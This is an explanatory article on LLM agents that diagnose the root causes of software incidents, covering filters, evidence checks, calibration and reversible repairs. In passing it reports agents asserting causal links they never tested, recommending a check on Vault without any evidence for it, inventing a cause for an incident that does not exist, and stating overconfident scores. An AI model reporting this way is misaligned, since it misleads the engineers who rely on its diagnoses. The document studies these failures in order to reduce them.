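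Atlassian has applied the same idea across its hundreds of services. CNCF's *Automating root cause analysis at scale* (2026) describes its method, which groups anomalies by signal type, time and the services' positions in the dependency graph, and assumes that faults spread along known dependencies. According to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026), the method produces a ranked list of hypotheses about where a failure began and how it spread. The list can include rival explanations, but it may omit the right one if the fault spread through something missing from the graph.

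### What a graph filter lets through

The shop has only six services, so it is possible to count the causal claims that a dependency graph can rule out. There are 30 possible claims of the form "A directly slowed B", and only three were true during the outage: stock-db slowed inventory, inventory slowed checkout, and checkout slowed frontend.

Suppose a filter rejects any claim that a fault spread between two services that don't call each other. The shop has five calls, and a fault can travel in either direction along each, so the filter accepts 10 of the 30 claims. It keeps the three true ones and rejects 20 of the 27 false ones. It rejects the claim that stock-db's stall spread to payment because "payment reads from stock-db", but accepts seven other false claims, including "Payment slowed checkout".

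A stricter filter could accept only claims that a service slowed its caller. Just two false claims would then pass, "payment slowed checkout" and "recommendations slowed frontend". But the filter would also reject true explanations in which a caller overwhelmed the service it calls, for example with retries. Riddell and colleagues' models often traced real routes from the wrong cause, so their explanations would have passed many such checks.

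The filter makes the opposite error when services share a machine. Suppose again that payment and inventory run on one machine, and compare a filter that knows only about calls with one that also knows about machines:

| Situation | Claim | True? | Calls only | Calls and machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines, disk stalls | Stock-db slowed payment | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Separate machines, disk stalls | Payment slowed checkout | No | Accepts | Accepts |
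| Shared machine, payment takes the processor time | Payment slowed inventory | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| Shared machine overheats | Payment slowed inventory | No | Rejects | Accepts |

Adding the machine to the graph makes the filter accept the true claim in the third row, but also the false one in the fourth. On a machine with ten services, the filter would accept any of 90 claims that one service slowed another, based on shared hardware alone. A more complete graph therefore leads the filter to reject fewer true claims but also fewer false ones.

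In OpenRCA's telecom system, a fault in a machine often appears only as slowness in the programs it hosts, with no sign in the machine's own metrics. *EviRCA* reports that turning off the step that groups those programs by machine cut the share of fully correct answers from 63% to about 25%. The step made little or no difference in OpenRCA's other two systems. PRAXIS had near-zero accuracy on the five faults in its benchmark that involved deployment settings or infrastructure, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to dependencies missing from its graphs.

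### Graphs that have gone out of date

A filter also depends on an up-to-date graph. If payment stopped reading from stock-db last month, a filter using an older graph would accept the false claim that it still does. If developers connected recommendations to inventory this afternoon, the same filter would reject a true account of a fault that spread through the new link.

PRAXIS reduces this risk by taking a snapshot of the service graph when an alert fires, from a monitor that updates the graph at regular intervals. Its code graphs also need updating, and rebuilding all of them took about two minutes for the test application. Cui and colleagues warn that a missing link can stop an investigation at the symptom, because the agent has no route to the cause.

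Access to the code can also reveal a dependency that the traces don't show. In one incident, an external database was returning empty results, and the recommendation service kept retrying without logging an error. The traces didn't show the connection to the database, and without the code, PRAXIS attributed the incident to the recommendation service's own slowness. When it had access to the code, it found the retry loop and the call to the database, then found that the database's storage had failed.

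This worked because the model could suggest a component that it hadn't reached through the traces. A strict filter would have blocked that suggestion, so it seems better to investigate a link outside the graph than to delete it automatically. In the shop, software could check "payment reads from stock-db" by searching payment's code and network connections for the database. It would find nothing and reject the claim, but it would keep a real link that was missing from the graph.

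### Lists without the true cause

A closed list creates a similar problem when it omits the right answer. Suppose the shop's list of suspects contains only the six services, but the real fault is in the network between inventory and stock-db. A model that could consider every cause might put 60% on the network, 30% on stock-db and 10% on inventory. If it has to choose from the list, the network's share disappears and the rest must add up to 100%:

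30 / (30 + 10) = 75%.

Stock-db's probability has risen from 30% to 75% without any new evidence. A report that gives only the final choice, or a confidence score calculated this way, would make a weak suspicion look like a strong diagnosis.

Benchmarks don't expose this problem because their lists always contain the answer. OpenRCA allows 14 components and eight reasons for its bank, and *EviRCA* acknowledges that real systems may not come with such lists or with a known number of faults. Jev's pipeline is partly protected because it can reject a suspect as a victim or as unrelated and move on to another, but its code must still supply the right component and category at some point.

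The simplest safeguard is to add "none of these" to the list of possible causes and send an incident to an engineer when the model chooses it. This would need its own test, including some incidents whose true cause is deliberately left off the list. A model that never chose "none of these" for those incidents would be guessing, even if it did well on the others.

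## Trials of checking an explanation before anyone acts on it

A model that sees only real dependencies and accurate measurements can still give a spurious explanation, such as "payment slowed checkout". Several teams therefore test the model's proposed cause before anyone acts on it. Some require more evidence or consult a second model, and others change the live system and see whether the symptom changes.

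### Five checks on one claim

If payment slowed checkout, several other things should also be true, and an engineer can look up each of them:

| Check | What the engineer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dependency exist? | Checkout calls payment | Pass |
| Did the cause come first? | The processor spike and the slow pages start in the same minute | Unclear |
| Do spans on that link show the effect? | Payment's span lasts 40 ms, as usual | Fail |
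| Does the signal stand out from a healthy baseline and from peer services? | Payment's processor spikes whenever the receipts job runs, while inventory's span is 127 times its usual length | Fail |
| Would a rival cause explain more? | Stock-db explains the whole delay | Fail |

For the last row, the engineer subtracts stock-db's added delay from the frontend's. Frontend, checkout, inventory and stock-db each took 1,890 ms longer than usual, and payment took no longer than usual, so the subtraction leaves no delay that payment could have caused.

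The timing check can reject a proposed cause that came after its supposed effect, but it's a poor way to choose between possible causes. Gopal and Krishnan's system did better without its rule to prefer the earliest anomaly. They also observed that OpenRCA's agent tends to pick the first anomaly it detects, which depends on the order of its queries rather than the order of events.

The baseline matters because some signals look abnormal even when there is no fault. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* reports that in OpenRCA's bank, an existing tool flagged two components as slow in 97 to 98% of fault-free periods, yet they were the root cause in only 7 to 14% of incidents. The tool's list of anomalies included the true root cause 99% of the time, but the true root cause had the highest anomaly score only 8% of the time.

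Agents often skip this comparison. Lu and colleagues found that it was missing from 26% of Sonnet's failed ThinkDepth.ai runs and 52% of Qwen's. Qwen also skipped comparing a suspect with its peers in 25% of its failed runs, against 2% for Sonnet. Both models usually checked the timing.

Some claims can't go through all five checks. If two services share a machine but don't call each other, no span connects them, and the engineer needs another measurement, such as how long one program waited for the processor. If the traces are missing, the third check gives no result, so the claim is untested rather than passed. A claim can pass every check and still be false if nobody recorded a common cause, such as an overheated machine.

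### DiagGuard

Lu and colleagues built a prototype, DiagGuard, from their list of errors, which covers evidence that agents fail to gather, misread or override. DiagGuard adds two defences to an unmodified diagnostic agent. Before the agent's first query, the Grounder gives it a profile of what the telemetry contains, including kinds of evidence that agents tend to overlook. The Verifier has the agent check its plans at the start for evidence it might skip or misread, and later reconcile its draft answer with the evidence. Both work through prompts and tools, and neither has access to the correct answer.

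In one incident, a faulty disk on a database's storage node showed up only as slow responses in services that depended on it. Without DiagGuard, the agent blamed the advertising service, whose readings are always noisy, and never looked at the storage. With DiagGuard, the agent checked the storage and named the right node.

DiagGuard raised accuracy in all fourteen configurations. On the 400 incidents of the AIOps 2025 dataset, it raised ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy by 6.5 points with Qwen and 9.0 with Doubao, a ByteDance model. The other twelve configurations paired six frameworks with each of the two models on the 57 RCA-100 incidents, where gains ranged from 3.5 to 35.1 points, with a median of 10.5.

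With 57 incidents, a gain of 3.5 points is only two more right answers, so several of the small gains could be luck. The largest gain, 35.1 points, is 20 more right answers and came from mABC with Doubao, which had solved only two incidents unaided. All fourteen configurations improved, which is much harder to attribute to luck, even though many of them share the same incidents.

Lu and colleagues also tested each defence alone, with ThinkDepth.ai and Doubao on AIOps 2025. The accuracy figures are averages over five runs:

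| Set-up | Right root cause | Right at least once in five runs | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | 43.5% | 62.3% | $0.09 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 65.8% | $0.17 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | 67.3% | $0.10 |
| Both | 52.5% | 73.0% | $0.16 |

The Grounder produced half the gain for about one cent. The Verifier nearly doubled the amount of text the agent processed. Some of the Verifier's gain may come from this extra processing rather than from its questions, because the plain agent was never tested while allowed to process as much text.

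The unaided agent found the right cause at least once in five runs for 62.3% of incidents (third column). A checker that could recognise the right answer among those five would add almost 19 points, about twice what DiagGuard added, though the five runs would cost $0.45.

DiagGuard had less effect on unsupported explanations. Across the 684 runs on RCA-100, the share of runs whose report asserted a link the agent had not tested fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. Agents became much less likely to abandon a source of evidence after an error or an empty result (from 15.1% to 4.7%). But they misread which side of a call a measurement described in 13.6% of runs, up from 11.8%, an increase small enough to be chance. DiagGuard evidently makes agents collect more evidence but not read it better, as also happened in Kim and colleagues' failed prompt trials.

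### A gate in ordinary code

An agent can ignore DiagGuard's instructions. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a stricter system, in which ordinary code can reject the agent's report. The system runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 with read-only tools. For a program that keeps crashing, for example, the code requires the program's state and logs. If either is missing, the code lists the gaps and the agent has to continue, unless it has run out of steps or tool calls.

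ARGUS identified the right root cause for all ten faults researchers injected into a test system. On closer grading, two diagnoses were only partly correct and three had evidence for only some of their claims. The researchers didn't test ARGUS without the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

In one case the report advised engineers to check the connection to Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, although Vault appeared nowhere in the evidence. Two raters had approved this advice before an experienced on-call engineer objected. The gate could not catch this because it checks which kinds of evidence the agent collected, not whether the evidence supports the report. In the shop, the payment service's state and processor metrics could satisfy such a rule even if the agent never opened the service's spans.

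### Drafting suspects and checking each one

Agents that investigate one idea at a time can get stuck on it. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesize-Then-Verify*, try to prevent this with a system called SpecRCA, which separates the guessing from the checking. Statistical software drafts a broad list of suspects from metrics, traces and logs. A small language model then examines all of them in parallel, asking three things about each:

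1. Could the suspect's own behaviour account for the failure?
2. Could one of its callers be the real cause?
3. Could one of the services it calls be the real cause?

If the software listed inventory as a suspected cause in the shop, the third question should shift the blame to stock-db. A larger model combines the results into a report.

On the AIOps 2022 dataset, SpecRCA ranked the right cause first in 61% of cases, against 34% for mABC and 22% for another agent, RCAgent. It took about 10 seconds per case, compared with 83 for mABC and 53 for RCAgent. This is weak evidence for the checking step, because the other two systems ran on a different model and there was no test of the drafted list without the checks. The drafting software already analyses the call graph and the slowest routes, so it may account for most of the accuracy. The paper's introduction puts the lead at about 12%, which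 doesn't match the 27 percentage points in its results.

### Would a second model make the same mistake?

SpecRCA's small model learned to check suspects by imitating Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have inherited some of that model's errors. Amazon's Kiro team consults models from three companies, which helps only to the extent that the models make errors on different incidents.

In an invented example, two models each name the right service in 60% of incidents, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of four other services. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right service in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of incidents and on the same wrong one in 0.4 × 0.4 / 4 = 4%, so when they agree, they are right 36 / 40 = 90% of the time.

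Now suppose that in 30% of incidents, the service with the most prominent symptoms is failing because of a fault elsewhere, and both models name it as the cause. In the remaining 70%, each model is right six times in seven, independently of the other. Each is still right 60% of the time overall. But they now agree on the right service in 51% of incidents and on a wrong one in 30%, so an answer they agree on is right only 63% of the time, three percentage points more than one model's answer alone.

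None of these trials measured how often two models blame the same wrong service in the same incident, but the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), which diagnoses Wi-Fi faults, computes a confidence score from the validity of the evidence, the stability of repeated runs and the agreement between models, but the score did not predict which diagnoses were correct. In Lu and colleagues' frameworks, two models sharing a framework produced very similar mixtures of errors, even with DiagGuard added (a similarity of 0.90, against 0.72 between frameworks). That comparison covers kinds of error, not single incidents, but it suggests that a second model with the same tools will miss much of the same evidence.

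Checking a claim against different evidence probably matters more than checking it with a different model. If the second model has to fetch the payment service's spans before it assesses the claim, it can refute the claim even if it would have made the same mistake from the same alerts.

### How sure is the model?

An engineer who can't check a diagnosis would at least like to know how likely it is to be right. A model's confidence is calibrated if 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. With Y = 1 for a right answer and c for the stated confidence, this is

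Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A tool that is always 95% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.35. If it were always 60% confident, its error would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out this limitation. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

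*PACE-LM* (2023) was the first substantial attempt to check explanations of incidents this way. It had GPT-4 read about 15 similar past incidents and decide whether they contained enough evidence to judge the new one. GPT-4 then rated the proposed cause, and software converted the two scores into a confidence level. On 3,000 test incidents, the calibration error was 0.053 to 0.084, depending on which model had proposed the causes. With the rating alone, it was 0.156 to 0.219, so the evidence check clearly helped.

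But GPT-4 also judged whether each proposed cause was correct, by comparing it with the one the engineers identified. If it favours certain plausible explanations, it could favour them both times and make the calibration look better than it is. People checked only GPT-4's diagnoses with at least 80% confidence, and rated 86% of them clearly similar or very similar to the true cause.

Simply asking a model for its confidence works badly. In the Wi-Fi study, the stated values had an AUROC of 0.57, and 71% of them were exactly 0.95. Newer models remain overconfident on general tests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight of them on difficult questions with images. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, and by as much as 60 points for others. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also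 finds that agents' confidence is consistently higher than their success rate, though still useful for ranking answers.

Senja and colleagues stopped using the model's own confidence because it varied between runs of the same incident. ARGUS now computes a confidence label from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as runbooks, that matched the alert. The published rules give "Very High" to seven of the ten test faults and "High" to the other three. Both diagnoses that were only partly correct get "Very High", while all three that get "High" were fully correct. Ten cases can't show that the label is misleading in general, but the label measures whether the queries worked rather than whether the diagnosis is true.

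Of the six engineers interviewed, two found the label useful, and three ignored it or thought it harmful. One warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports a trial at the company Westermo in which engineers had trouble interpreting confidence values but valued the quoted log lines, even when they rejected the diagnosis.

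### Letting the model decline to answer

If a tool's confidence scores rank answers well enough, they can still be used to decide when it should withhold an answer. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which covers general reasoning and agent tasks, withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest by 4.8 points on average. Only 28% of the withheld answers were right, so a company would lose little by sending such cases to a person. Models' own decisions to abstain also track correctness to some extent. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models declined more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right, in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

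Incident diagnosis has fewer such tests. In a trial by the vendor *Causely* (2026), the coding agent Codex was asked to find the cause of an incident that did not exist. It linked old connection errors in a checkout log to a restart of another service 74 minutes earlier. Once Causely's software could return "no active root cause", the agent had grounds to conclude that nothing was wrong. This is a single example from a company selling the remedy, but it matches the behaviour of Cornacchia and colleagues' agents on healthy systems.

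A useful trial would include incidents with no fault and incidents with too little evidence to identify a cause. It would report how many right answers the tool withheld as well as how many wrong ones, because a tool that always declined to answer would never mislead anyone but would withhold every right answer.

### Changing one thing to test the cause

When the measurements fit two explanations, an engineer can still test them by changing the system. In the shop, the safest way to test "payment slowed checkout" is to pause only the receipts job, so that payment can still charge customers. Checkout should recover if payment was slowing it, and stay near 1,955 ms if stock-db was the cause.

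The symptom may also disappear by coincidence, for example if the disk recovers in the same minute. An engineer can guard against this by restarting the job to see whether the slowness returns, or by making the change on one copy of a service and comparing it with the others.

A test also has to remove only the suspected cause. A restart clears memory, drops connections and may move a program to another machine, so recovery after a restart fits many explanations. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) explains that restarts solved eight of ITBench's repair problems because the software that injected the faults didn't recognise the restarted programs.

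A copy of the system, which researchers on security incidents call a digital twin, is a safer place to experiment. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), software builds a twin from snapshots of the affected components and tries recovery actions there first. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) also replays the suspected attack in a twin to check the diagnosis. The method suits faults in software and settings, but a copy of the shop on new machines would have a healthy disk, so it would not reproduce the stall.

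Benchmarks built on recorded incidents, such as Wang and colleagues' Cloud-OpsBench, can't measure how well agents test an explanation by changing the system, because agents can't change anything in a recording.

### Repairs that software can reverse

Stratus, the agent that Clark and colleagues later tested on SREGym, treats each repair as a trial that software can reverse:

1. It records the state of the system.
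2. It carries out a repair of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity of the failure again. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, another program undoes the commands in reverse order.

Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. It may rise during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, moving programs off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it settles at 9. In another, a bad software version raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo step brings it back to 15.

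With GPT-4o on 13 repair problems, the undo step made a large difference:

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Repeated attempts alone solved one more problem, and adding undo solved another six. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs leave the system in a worse state, making the next attempt harder. On a separate set of problems, Stratus found the right root cause only 35% of the time. Being able to undo failed attempts therefore seems to make up for a good deal of poor diagnosis, although the test was small, with 13 problems, and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

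Under the severity rule, Stratus can still keep a change based on a false explanation. Restarting payment in the shop would clear its processor alert, so severity would fall and Stratus would keep the change. It would not declare the incident over, because it also checks that the original alert has cleared, and frontend would still be slow. But some customers would have lost their purchases during the restart, and no undo step could restore those purchases.

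The guarantee also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every change has an exact reverse. Stratus refuses irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains hard for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. Evidence from companies' live systems is also scarce. A survey, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), lists reversible actions among the recommended practices for agents but notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

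### Faults that nobody can safely test or undo

Some actions have lasting effects outside the system. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on 36 business workflows with failures partway through. The paper describes a payment provider that charges a customer, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and restoring the shop's earlier settings won't return the money. The agent has to ask the provider whether the first charge went through.

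Other faults make even a brief experiment dangerous:

| Situation in the shop | Why a test or an undo may fail |
|---|---|
| The suspected fault is in payment's memory | A restart erases the evidence |
| Stock-db's disk is failing | A heavy read test could finish it off |
| The standby copy of stock-db is slightly behind | Switching to it could lose recent orders, and switching back means merging two sets of records |
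| Traffic is heavy and callers retry often | A short pause could start a retry storm that continues after the pause ends |

In the last case, Stratus would find its undo complete and the system still failing.

Engineers can often restore service in these situations without knowing the exact cause. Chen and colleagues give the example of moving work from a faulty machine to a healthy one before anyone knows which part has failed. The engineers can then examine the faulty machine while no customers depend on it, provided they leave it running rather than restart it.
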